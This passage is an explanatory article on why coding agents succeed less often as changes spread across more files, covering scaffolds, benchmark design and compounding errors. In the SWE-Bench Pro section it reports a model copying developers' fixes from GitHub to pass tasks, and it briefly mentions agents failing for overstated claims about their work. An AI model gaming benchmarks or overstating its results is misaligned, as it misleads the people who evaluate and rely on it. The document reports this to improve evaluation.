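# Why coding agents fail on changes spanning many files, and what it signals

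## What is a multi-file change, and how are coding agents tested on it?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop to complete a programming task. Programmers use these agents to fix bugs, add features and reorganise existing code. Most large programs consist of hundreds or thousands of files, and an edit to one file often requires an edit to another. A multi-file change is one that is correct only if edits in two or more files agree with one another.

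Researchers test coding agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically graded tasks, and how well an agent does depends a good deal on the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of 642 tasks, each within a single repository (a project's files and their history). A month earlier, *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that the same model solved 35% of tasks that need matching edits in two or three repositories.

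### The agent loop and the scaffold

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then either requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, or writes a final message to the user, which ends the turn. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes its final message.

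Opening a file, changing a line and running the program's tests are all tool calls. In a typical attempt, the agent reads some code, edits it, runs the tests, gets an error message and edits again. The loop stops when the model stops requesting tools, whether or not the job is complete. Nothing in the loop itself leads the agent to a file unless the request or an earlier output has pointed to it.

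The prompt grows with each call, and one turn can contain hundreds of calls. Every model has a context window, the most text it can consider at once. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it, replacing it with a shorter version, and then continues.

The software around the model is called the scaffold, or harness. It gives the model tools, feeds it results and determines when the model stops. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven such systems. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines and a single tool, the command line. Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools and a permission system, and it can start other agents. The basic abilities are still much the same across scaffolds. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) covers thirteen open-source scaffolds and reports that every one that lets the model choose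 its own steps can read, search, edit and run code.

The scaffold's effect on the score is less settled. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) measured differences of 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds with the same model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds and also repeated runs with nothing changed, a control the first study lacked. On 45 hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning with nothing changed. For one model, however, the cost of a run varied three- to fourfold between scaffolds.

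Those 45 tasks, however, come from a benchmark in which most changes touch one file, and the scaffold may matter more on larger changes. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on changes that average more than eleven files. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 21.8% with mini-SWE-agent and 41.2% with OpenHands, a fuller scaffold, a gap too wide to attribute to chance. A score reflects both the model and the scaffold, so it would be careless to report one on large changes without naming both.

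### An example: a shop moves its prices to cents

Suppose a small online shop stores its prices as decimal dollars, so the price of a mug is 19.99. The owner wants to store whole cents instead, 1999, because computers make small rounding errors when they add decimal fractions. Five places in the program all have to use the new format.

| Place | What has to change | What happens if this place alone stays as it was |
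|---|---|---|
| Database model | Store whole numbers, and multiply existing prices by 100 | The web page shows the mug at $0.20 |
| Web interface | Divide by 100 before showing a price | The web page shows the mug at $1,999.00 |
| Checkout | Stop multiplying by 100 before sending the amount to the card company, which expects cents | The customer pays $1,999.00 |
| Monthly report | Divide the total by 100 | Revenue comes out a hundred times too high |
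| Tests | Expect 1999 where they used to expect 19.99 | Correct code fails |

Programmers call two pieces of code coupled when changing one requires changing the other to keep them consistent. Some coupling is easy to see. The web interface and the checkout both import the database model, meaning that each has a line near the top naming the model's file. A programmer can follow those lines to every call site, or place that uses the price.

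The monthly report has no such line. When a customer pays, the checkout sends a message containing labelled values, one of which is labelled "price". The report is a separate program that collects these messages at the end of the month and adds up the "price" values. Neither file refers to the other. After the change, the report still runs without an error, but it prints $4,000,000 for a month that brought in $40,000. A search for "price" would find the report, along with every other line that contains the word, but someone would need a reason to search and would then have to read the results.

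Alternatively, the checkout could convert cents back to dollars just before it sends the message, and the report could stay unchanged. Either design works as long as both ends of the message follow the same convention.

### Four kinds of multi-file change

The simplest kind of multi-file change is the same edit repeated at many call sites. Shi and colleagues give an example from F Prime, NASA's framework for flight software, whose developers moved the code from one shared file of definitions to a new one. The change touched 244 files but added only 591 lines and removed 514, an average of between four and five lines per file. Once a programmer knows the edit for one file, most of the remaining work is finding the other files that need it.

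In a second kind of change, a provider and its users change together. The provider is code that offers a function, a setting or a data format, and the users are the code that relies on it. For example, Sentry, which makes error-monitoring software, added a setting to its toolkit for the PHP language that accepts either a positive whole number or no value. Its two add-ons for the web frameworks Laravel and Symfony then had to accept the same values and pass them on. The edits look different in each place, but they all follow the same contract between provider and users. Wang and colleagues put 96 of their 120 tasks in this class. In the other 24, several repositories each need their own version of one behaviour, as when Sentry's Go, Python and Ruby toolkits must all follow a new policy. This resembles the repeated edit, except that the programmer has to write it again in each language.

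Keeping a provider and its users in agreement can even require edits that look opposite. One task involves gRPC, a system programs use to call one another over a network. The Java side had to start sending only positive time limits, while the Go side had to keep accepting the zeros that older programs send, so copying one side's rule to the other would have been wrong.

A feature can also cross layers, the levels of a program from the screen to the stored data. Users of Nextcloud, an open-source office suite, wanted one default reminder for timed appointments and another for all-day events. The calendar had to offer two settings, the server had to validate and store them, and a library had to pass them between the two. The feature doesn't work if any of these changes is missing.

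Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does, for instance by splitting up a file that has grown too large. A migration moves code or data from an old form to a new one, and may change behaviour. In such work, the aim is often to keep a long list of things the same.

These kinds overlap. F Prime's change was a refactoring made through a repeated edit. The shop's move to cents is a migration in which the database model is the provider for the web interface and the checkout.

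### From a commit to a benchmark task

Most benchmarks of this type take their tasks from work that human developers have already done. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) starts from two consecutive saved states of a repository, called commits, from just before and just after an issue was fixed. It splits the difference between them into a test patch, which holds the new or altered tests, and a reference patch, which holds everything else. The agent receives the code from before the fix and a description of what to achieve, but doesn't see either patch.

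*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for testing coding agents. It started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are changes that developers submit for review, from twelve popular Python projects. It selected those that had been merged, resolved a reported issue and changed test files. It then ran the tests with and without the developers' solution and kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

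The tests fall into two groups, both defined in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Fail-to-pass tests fail on the starting code and pass once the developers' solution is in place, so they check the new behaviour. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after, so they check that nothing else broke. In the shop, one fail-to-pass test might store a mug's price as 1999 and check that the web page shows $19.99. The old code shows $1,999.00, so the test fails. A test that a customer can log in would be pass-to-pass. A pure refactoring doesn't change behaviour, so a fail-to-pass test for it generally has to rely on a new name or file location.

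Hidden tests also depend on conventions that the agent cannot guess. For example, a test might pass the monthly report a message with a price of 1999 and check that the revenue is $19.99. An equally good design, in which the checkout converts the price back to dollars, would fail this test. The task description therefore has to specify the convention. Jimenez and colleagues used the text of the original issue, which averaged 195 words. Deng and colleagues added human-written requirements and, where needed, the names of the functions that the tests call. Shi and colleagues rewrote every description from scratch. Some tests still check details that the description omits, and Wang and colleagues relaxed such checks in 87 of their 120 tasks.

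The starting code must not contain the answer either. The tasks come from public projects, so an agent can usually download the fix. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the developers' solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When GitHub was blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The researchers now cut the agent off from everything except the model itself, remove the project's later history, and run the tests on a fresh copy of the code with only the agent's edits applied.

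Grading is all-or-nothing: a task counts as failed if any required test fails, however much of the work is right. The resolve rate is the share of tasks on which every required test passes. Wang and colleagues write the rule for one task as a product over the set $T$ of repositories that need changes:

$$\text{Success} = \prod_{r \in T} y_r$$

Here $y_r$ is 1 if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test in repository $r$ passes, and 0 otherwise, so one zero makes the whole product zero. Suppose an agent converts the shop's database, web page and checkout correctly but does not update the report. It scores zero, the same as an agent that does nothing, if a test covers the report, and gets full marks if no test does.

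### How large the tasks are

The usual measure of a task's spread is the number of files in the reference patch. Early benchmarks contain few multi-file changes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected from SWE-bench in 2024 after human screening. The blog post *Do SWE-Agents Solve Multi-File Issues Like Humans?* reports that 429 of these tasks (about 86%) change one file and 71 change more. Later benchmarks were designed to include larger changes.

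| Benchmark | Tasks | Files in the reference patch | Lines changed | What the file count includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (2023), Jimenez and colleagues | 2,294 | 1.7 on average | 32.8 on average | Solution without tests |
| SWE-Bench Pro (2025), Deng and colleagues | 731 in the public part | 4.1 on average | 107.4 on average | Solution without tests |
| SWE-Bench ProMax (2026), Shi and colleagues | 170 | 11.5 on average | 261.6 on average | Solution without tests; with tests, 15.9 files |
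| WideSWE (2026), Wang and colleagues | 120 | 13 at the median | 416 at the median | Everything, including tests, documentation, settings and generated files |

The last two rows are hard to compare. WideSWE's 13 files include tests, so the closest comparison is SWE-Bench ProMax's average of 15.9. But a few enormous changes, such as F Prime's, raise that average, and only 30% of SWE-Bench ProMax tasks alter more than ten files. These numbers don't show which benchmark has the larger typical task, but both clearly have larger tasks than SWE-bench.

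A file count also reflects how the human developers solved the task, and they may have edited more files than it required. *Do SWE-Agents Solve Multi-File Issues Like Humans?* examined the ten highest-scoring agents of late 2024 on the 71 multi-file tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For 29 of the tasks, at least one agent passed every test, and for 20 of those 29, an agent did so by editing only one file. Some of these single-file patches may be neater than the originals, for example if they convert the price back to dollars at checkout so that the report doesn't need to change. Others may have left a second place broken that the tests didn't cover, and test results alone can't distinguish the two.

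## How far does success fall as edits spread across more files?

Few researchers have scored the same agent on small and large changes from the same benchmark, which is necessary to measure how success falls with the number of files. When they have, success typically fell by more than half between changes to one file and changes to a few, and most models solved almost nothing at ten files or more. But those models all came out by the end of 2025. There is less evidence on newer models, and much of it is a low score on large changes with no score on small changes for comparison.

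### From one file to a few

The earliest of these measurements, from early 2025, is now mostly of historical interest. *Do SWE-Agents Solve Multi-File Issues Like Humans?* gives the scores of the ten leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, both overall and on its 71 multi-file tasks. Subtracting the multi-file results from the overall results gives their scores on the 429 single-file tasks. Five of the ten appear below.

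| Agent, late 2024 | Single-file tasks solved | Multi-file tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | 61% | 21% |
| OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58% | 25% |
| Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 18% |
| nFactorial | 55% | 14% |
| Composio SWE-Kit | 55% | 8% |

All ten agents solved between 55% and 61% of the single-file tasks, but on multi-file tasks the best solved three times as many as the worst. With only 71 multi-file tasks, the ranking on them is uncertain. Amazon's 15 successes, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 13% to 32%. But the gap between single-file and multi-file success rates is much too large to be chance.

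The multi-file tasks here spanned few files on average, though. Fakorede, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) report in *MobileDev-Bench* that the average reference patch in SWE-bench Verified changes 1.2 files. If that is right, the 71 multi-file tasks average between two and three files each. Some needed changes to even fewer. All ten agents solved the same three multi-file tasks, and in each, the human developers had changed two files, one of which no agent touched.

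The single-file tasks were also unusually easy. Deng and colleagues count 161 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that require changing only one or two lines, and presumably most of these involve a single file. So the table compares many tiny fixes with a few modest ones, and it can't show how often agents succeed on changes across ten files.

### Ten files and more

SWE-Bench Pro, from September 2025, leaves out changes of ten lines or fewer, so even its single-file tasks require some work. Deng and colleagues grouped the 731 public tasks by the number of files in the reference patch and found that success fell sharply as the number rose. The gap between stronger and weaker models widened beyond three files. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 still solved more than 10% of the tasks with ten or more files, while open models solved almost none.

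Some of those models had low success rates overall, so they had little room to drop. In the runs behind this breakdown, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of all tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7%, but the open model Qwen-3 32B solved only 3.4%. The groups with the largest changes are also small, with only about 20 to 30 tasks each. In a group of 25, a score "above 10%" can mean three solved tasks, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 30%.

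The limits on these runs may have made the fall steeper. To save computing costs, Deng and colleagues stopped each attempt after 50 turns or $2 of spending. Opening and then editing ten files, one per turn, takes 20 of those turns and leaves 30 for searching and running tests. The spending limit mattered too. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.6% of tasks in these runs and 42.7% in the paper's main evaluation, for which the paper mentions no spending limit. The file-count breakdown comes only from the cheaper runs, so some of the large tasks may have failed because the budget ran out.

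A year later, strong models could solve nearly all of the benchmark's tasks. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the version repaired by Dan and colleagues, failing about four of 642 tasks. Even if only 20 tasks with ten or more files survived the repair and all four failures were among them, the agent would still have solved 80% of that group. The repaired set has 89 fewer tasks than the original and may have lost some of its hardest large changes. Still, for changes of this size, a strong model's success rate now seems to fall little or not at all as edits spread across more files, as long as the changes stay within one repository and come with a detailed description.

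### Mobile apps, and what happens when the model knows the files

The steepest fall on record comes from mobile apps. Fakorede and colleagues collected 407 tasks from 19 apps for Android, React Native and Flutter (the last two are toolkits for building one app for several kinds of phone). The reference patches change a median of five files and a mean of 12.9. Four models attempted every task twice, once having to work out which files to change and once with the exact list of files from the reference patch. The table shows results for the two stronger models.

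| Files in the reference patch | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5, finds the files | Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the files | GPT-5.2, finds the files | GPT-5.2, given the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 15.5% | 25.4% | 15.5% | 19.7% |
| 2–3 | 89 | 4.5% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 4–5 | 52 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 0% | 1.9% |
| 6–10 | 70 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| 11 or more | 125 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the models had to find the files themselves, none of the four solved any of the 195 tasks with six or more files. A list of the files helped two of the models with single-file tasks but made hardly any difference on tasks with more files. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model Qwen3-Coder did worse with the list than without it. Fakorede and colleagues read the patches and found that models with a full list often made unnecessary changes that broke other things. But on tasks with eleven or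 more files, the models edited only 8% to 35% of the listed files on average.

The table gives only a rough idea of how much a list of the files helps, and it doesn't rule out finding the files as a problem, because the two sets of runs differ in other ways. Without the list, the model wrote several patches and the software chose the best. With the list, it wrote only one, which may have made the list look less useful than it was. But the researchers also turned off Claude's extended reasoning and set GPT-5.2's to low in the runs without a list, and left both at their defaults in the runs with one. That may have made the list look more useful than it was.

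A bigger reservation is that the researchers didn't use a coding agent in the usual sense. They used Agentless, a fixed procedure in which the model picks the places to change and then writes a patch. It can't run the tests, read the errors and try again. Deng and colleagues had tried Agentless on SWE-Bench Pro and set it aside because it had difficulty editing several files. It had done no worse than the typical agent on SWE-bench Verified's multi-file tasks, but most of those required changes to only two files. The results for mobile apps probably understate how well a real agent with the same models would have done. They also rest on few successes, since the four models together solved only 28 different tasks when they had to find the files themselves.

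Success fell just as steeply with the number of changed lines. In the runs without a list, the models solved 14% to 16% of the tasks with at most ten changed lines, at most 1.5% of those with 51 to 100, and none with more than 500. The median reference patch was 7 lines for solved tasks and 106 for unsolved ones. The models also did worse on tasks that mix file types. An app's text, screen layouts and build settings often sit in separate files from its code, and 167 of the tasks involve at least two file types. Each model solved at most 0.6% of these, while the models solved 5.0% to 6.7% of the tasks that involve one type.

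A change that touches more files usually also involves more lines and more types of file, so none of these figures isolates the effect of spread. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) lists more than a dozen measures of a patch that might matter, including the number of separate edits and how deeply the files are nested in folders. Multi-file bugs also seem harder to begin with. In *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), agents only had to write a test that reproduces a bug, not fix it, but in most programming languages they still did worse on bugs whose fix changes several files.

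### Patch size in newer agents

The benchmark *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) offers a different view, based on the size of the agent's own patch. Its 199 tasks are set in Scorch, an open-source program that speeds up calculations on large arrays of numbers by translating them into compiled code. Nearly all the tasks ask for a new feature, and many require coordinated changes to several stages of the translation. The tasks have no reference patches, so Yan and Kjolstad compared the patches agents wrote when they succeeded with those from failed attempts.

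| Model | Tasks passed | Median lines changed, successes | Median lines changed, failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 36.2% | 485 | 758 | +56% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22.1% | 334 | 518 | +55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.7% | 591 | 854 | +45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.7% | 324 | 418 | +29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 693 | 774 | +12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.8% | 808 | 897 | +11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.7% | 800 | 690 | −14% |

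Failed patches were larger than successful ones for six of the seven models and shorter for the other, Claude Opus 4.6. The gap was small for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest scores and were the newest models tested from their developers.

A failed patch may be long because the agent got stuck and kept adding code, rather than because the task was large. GPT-5.3-Codex made 13 edits in a typical failed attempt and 5 in a successful one, which suggests that it was struggling more than that the tasks were larger. Claude Opus 4.7 made 10 edits in a typical failed attempt and 11 in a successful one. Qwen3-Coder also made about the same number in both, so its longer failed patches may reflect larger tasks.

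A patch succeeds if it passes the program's existing tests and the tests the agent wrote for the new feature. There are no independent hidden tests, so a pass doesn't prove the feature is complete. An agent that writes many tests also produces a longer patch and has more ways to fail.

Task description length gives a cleaner comparison because the agent has no influence over it. Yan and Kjolstad divided the tasks by description length into four groups of about 50. Descriptions in the longest group typically contain a design that runs from the data structures through several stages of the translation to the tests. Between the third group and the longest, success fell from 48% to 12% for GPT-5.3-Codex, from 44% to 16% for GPT-5.4, from 66% to 38% for GPT-5.5 and from 40% to 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 fell less, from 50% to 42%, and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 58% to 74%, its best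 result in any group.

Claude Opus 4.7 also passed 19 of the 20 tasks that add a new way of storing an array, which often means changing several parts of the program. GPT-5.5 passed 11. The two models have similar overall scores, so this gap suggests that broad changes aren't hard for all models for the same reason. But the benchmark covers only one program, and the 31 tasks that both models failed were mostly changes to the program's core, such as redesigning how it stores compiled code for reuse.

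### Low scores without a baseline

Agents often fail on the large changes in SWE-Bench ProMax and WideSWE. Neither benchmark has single-file tasks, so the scores don't show how much better the same agents would do on small changes in the same projects.

SWE-Bench ProMax contains 170 refactorings in seven programming languages, which Shi and colleagues selected from 29,782 candidates. They excluded changes to a single file. Each attempt could take up to 300 steps and cost up to $10, much more generous limits than those behind the SWE-Bench Pro breakdown. GPT-5.2 scored highest, with 41.2% in OpenHands, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 38.8% and the open models GLM-5 and Qwen3.5 with 36.5% each.

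Shi and colleagues contrast the 41.2% with the scores above 75% that leading agents get on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is loose, because the two benchmarks differ in language, projects and type of work as well as size. Results also vary widely within SWE-Bench ProMax. GPT-5.2 solved 75% of the C refactorings and 19% of the Java ones, a wider gap than the one between the two benchmarks. These figures are rough, since there are only 24 tasks per language on average, but some large refactorings are clearly much easier than others. The six models date from the winter of 2025–26, so the scores are most of a year old.

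WideSWE is more recent and spreads the work further, across two or three repositories. Wang and colleagues gave each agent one request and a folder with all the repositories that needed changes. Most folders also held up to 20 related repositories that didn't need changes, and the agent had to decide which to edit. Half of the 120 tasks are bug fixes and half are new features.

| Model and scaffold | All tasks | Bug fixes | Features | Repositories completed |
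|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Codex CLI | 42.5% | 41.7% | 43.3% | 63.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, Claude Code | 37.5% | 48.3% | 26.7% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 35.0% | 41.7% | 28.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Code | 32.5% | 33.3% | 31.7% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 26.7% | 38.3% | 15.0% | 47.8% |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 20.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Code | 10.8% | 21.7% | 0% | 15.8% |

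The best agent, GPT-5.6-sol in the command-line version of OpenAI's Codex, completed at least one repository in 100 of the 120 tasks (83%), but completed every repository in only 51 of those 100. It got no credit for the repositories it completed in the other 49, so its task score depends partly on all-or-nothing scoring.

The features generally have larger reference patches than the bug fixes, so comparing the two gives a rough indication of how success changes with patch size. Five of the models had success rates 13 to 23 percentage points lower on features than on bug fixes. GPT-5.6-sol did about equally well on both, whichever scaffold it used. Features differ from bug fixes in more than size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but the result resembles the pattern in TensorBench, where larger changes greatly reduced some models' success rates and hardly affected others'.

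Wang and colleagues also compared tasks by how many repositories they involve. All seven combinations of model and scaffold did worse with three repositories than with two, but the evidence is thin because only 13 tasks involve three. GPT-5.6-sol in Codex, for example, solved 5 of those 13 (38%) and 46 of the other 107 (43%), so one more success on a three-repository task would have reversed the order.

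Both benchmarks use public code. *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) covers ten tasks in private code that Specific Labs licensed from working businesses. In one, an invoicing service has stopped charging tax. The agent has to restore the right tax for each business, which may set its own rate, use an outside tax service or charge nothing. It also has to respect customers' exemptions, keep issuing invoices when the tax service rejects an address, and report each sale once the invoice is settled. The instructions are shorter and less complete than those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the agent has to work out the rest from the code and the connected services.

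Eight agents each attempted all ten tasks eight times. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 33.8%, a difference of four attempts out of 80. Repeated attempts make the scores more precise without making the tasks more representative, and each task still accounts for a tenth of an agent's score. Specific Labs describes changes that often cross several services, so the scores are consistent with agents struggling with broad changes. They are equally consistent with brief instructions or unfamiliar business rules being the main obstacle.

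### The newest models

Scores on SWE-bench Verified are now high. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (November 2026) gives results for 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI scaffold. The table shows some of these beside results on WideSWE and Real-SWE. A dash means the model was not part of that comparison.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | WideSWE, best scaffold | Real-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
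| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | 88.4% | – | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.2% | 35.0% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.4% | – | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 42.5% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 10.8% | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | – | 20.0% | 28.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 38.8% |

On SWE-bench Verified, where most tasks change one file, the six models with scores are within seven points of one another. Their scores vary more on WideSWE and Real-SWE, and the models rank differently on the two. GPT-5.6 Sol solved about four times as many WideSWE tasks as Gemini 3.8 Flash, but had about half Gemini's success rate on Real-SWE. The scaffold may explain part of this, since Gemini ran in Claude Code for one benchmark and in Google's own scaffold for the other, while GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex for both. A model's score on mostly small fixes evidently doesn't predict its score on larger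 work well, and even its score on one set of large changes may not predict its score on another.

An overall score doesn't show how steeply success falls either. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 447 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its score on the 71 multi-file tasks could be anywhere from 25%, if all 53 failures were multi-file tasks, to 100%, if none were. If it solved 95% of the single-file tasks, its multi-file score would be 55%. That would be a large improvement on the 21% of Amazon's agent in late 2024, but still 40 points below its single-file score.

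There appears to be no published breakdown of success by file count for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the best public models of December 2026. Anyone with a model's task-by-task results on SWE-bench Verified could easily fill part of this gap by splitting them by the number of files in each reference patch, since the patches are public. That would mainly cover changes to two or three files. Measuring changes to ten or more would require a benchmark that includes both small and large tasks from the same projects, with enough large ones to give a reliable score.

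## Is the number of files the cause, or a sign of harder tasks?

The number of files is probably both a cause of failure and a sign of harder tasks, but nobody has measured how much is due to each. A change that touches more files is usually also longer, takes a human developer more time and has to pass more tests, and any of these could lower an agent's success rate. A task with more parts also has more chances to fail, even if the agent does each part as reliably as before. This effect alone is enough to explain the lower success rate on three-repository tasks in WideSWE, the benchmark of changes across two or three repositories. No published experiment appears to have spread the same change over more files while keeping everything else the same.

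### What grows along with the file count

Changes that span more files also tend to change more lines. In the mobile-app tasks from the previous section, success fell about as steeply with the number of changed lines as with the number of files. Working time also grows with the number of files, since a developer has to open, understand and edit each one.

Larger changes also tend to come with more tests. The pass rates that Wang and colleagues report imply an average of 37 tests of new behaviour for each feature and 10 for each bug fix, and the features have larger reference patches. Larger changes probably have more unstated requirements too, because every file is another place where the original developers chose a name, a format or a default value that a test may check.

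A falling success rate alone can't show whether agents fail because a change spans many files or because it is a harder task. Suppose an agent solves 60% of one-file tasks and 20% of ten-file tasks, and the ten-file tasks also take a developer ten times as long. The agent could get these scores by struggling only with long tasks or only with tasks spread across many files. To tell which, researchers would need long changes to a single file and short changes to many files, but benchmarks contain few of either. Even SWE-Bench Pro has too few tasks with ten or more files to divide them further by length.

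Raw comparisons sometimes contradict one another. In the mobile-app tasks, models did far worse when a change mixed several types of file. In WideSWE, all seven combinations of model and scaffold did better on bug fixes whose code spanned several families of programming languages than on fixes within one family. Mixing languages is unlikely to make a bug easier to fix, so the multi-language bugs were probably easier for some other reason.

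A correlation across tasks can even be the reverse of the true effect. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on the same 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Every agent took more steps in its failed attempts than in its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But among agents attempting the same task, the successful ones took more steps, 44.0 on average against 39.6 for those that failed. Hard tasks take more steps and fail more often, which hid the benefit of the extra steps in the first comparison.

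Researchers can't study file count the same way, because each task has one reference patch, so holding the task fixed also holds the file count fixed. To vary the file count, they have to change the task itself.

### How small error rates compound

Suppose a task needs $n$ edits and the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, regardless of how the others turn out. Under all-or-nothing scoring, its chance of solving the task is

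$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

| Chance of getting each edit right | 1 edit | 10 edits | 20 edits | 50 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 98% | 98% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 99.8% | 99.8% | 98% | 96% | 90% |

An agent that gets 98% of its edits right fails almost two thirds of the tasks that need 50 edits. Raising its accuracy to 99.8% would barely change its results on small tasks, but it would lift its success on 50-edit tasks from 36% to 90%. So when a newer model's success falls less steeply with the size of the change, the model may just be making fewer mistakes everywhere, without having become any better at keeping its edits consistent with each other.

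The formula assumes that edits succeed or fail independently, but often they don't. By the formula, an agent with a 98% chance of getting each file right would complete F Prime's 244-file change less than 1% of the time. But the edit is nearly the same in every file, so an agent could write a short script to make all 244 edits, and they would mostly be right or wrong together. An agent that misreads the request may likewise get every edit wrong. When failures cluster like this, agents get more tasks entirely right than the formula predicts from the same average success rate per edit. Agents can also run tests and fix what they missed, which raises the chance that each edit ends up right.

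Other dependencies may make an edit harder because it has to match several others. For example, the shop's monthly report has to use the same unit as the checkout. The chance of getting each edit right would then fall as the number of edits grows. Task success would fall faster than the formula predicts, because the difficulty of coordinating edits would add to the compounding risk of error in any long list of edits.

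The declines in the previous section are roughly as steep as they would be if the risk of failure compounded with each file. Amazon's agent solved 61% of single-file tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If each file in a larger task were as hard as one of those tasks, the agent would solve 37% of two-file tasks and 23% of three-file tasks. It solved 21% of the multi-file tasks, which average between two and three files. On the mobile apps, GPT-5.2 solved 15.5% of single-file tasks. At that rate, it would solve two in a row 2.4% of the time, and it solved 2.2% of the tasks with two or three files.

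This is only a rough check. An agent has to understand the request only once, however many files it edits, so a second file is probably easier than a second task. If so, compounding would explain less of the decline, and coordination or harder tasks would explain more.

### Success per repository in WideSWE

WideSWE allows a better check because Wang and colleagues report how often each repository's part was correct as well as how often the whole task was. The table applies the formula to the best combination, GPT-5.6-sol in Codex.

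| Repositories in the task | Tasks | Success per repository | Task success if independent | Actual task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 107 | 63.1% | 39.8% | 43.0% |
| 3 | 13 | 66.7% | 29.6% | 38.5% |

The agent's success rate per repository was slightly higher in the three-repository tasks, so the drop in task success can be explained without the agent doing worse on each part. It solved a few more tasks than expected if success in one repository were independent of success in the others (46 rather than about 43, and 5 rather than about 4), but differences this small could easily be chance.

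All 13 three-repository tasks are features, while the two-repository tasks also include bug fixes. Leaving out the bug fixes changes the results little. On the 47 two-repository features, success was 65% per repository and 45% per task. The larger problem is that 13 tasks is a very small sample, and going from two repositories to three is a small increase. Three-repository tasks may also require less work in each repository, which could hide the added difficulty of coordinating changes.

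The formula works for most of the other combinations too. Each bug fix involves two repositories, and on these tasks, six of the seven combinations solved two to four percentage points more than independence predicts. The exception, Gemini 3.8 Flash, completed 27% of the repositories, which predicts 7% of the tasks, but it solved 22%. Gemini often spent a whole attempt investigating without writing the fix, so when it failed on one repository, it tended to fail on the other too.

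Individual tests are much less independent than repositories. GPT-5.6-sol in Codex passed 81.7% of the tests of new behaviour and solved 42.5% of the tasks. If tests passed or failed independently, it would solve about 1% of tasks with 23 of these tests, the average number. One missing function can make a dozen tests fail, so failures are concentrated in some tasks while others have none.

For the same reason, the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close an agent came to solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 71% of the new-behaviour tests and solved 27% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 5 passed 47% of the tests and solved 35% of the tasks. In *SWE-CoWork* (November 2026), agents passed about 63% of tests but completed fewer than 8% of assignments, an even wider gap. A few omissions in nearly every assignment can produce a gap of that size, even if the agents did most of the work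 correctly.

Requirements other than tests can also compound. *sudo L7* (2026) evaluates whether coding agents can take on the responsibilities of a senior engineer. More than half of its pass criteria concern something other than working code, so an agent can write correct code and still fail for one overstated claim. The strongest agents pass only about half of their attempts.

### Adjusting for how hard a task is

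Statisticians often try to separate correlated measures with a regression, which estimates how the outcome varies with one measure while the others stay fixed. *Kozuchi Agent* (Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) reports such a regression for Fujitsu's coding agent, which solved 374 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agent succeeded on 81.7% of tasks when its own patch changed at most four lines, and on 41.7% when it changed more than 100.

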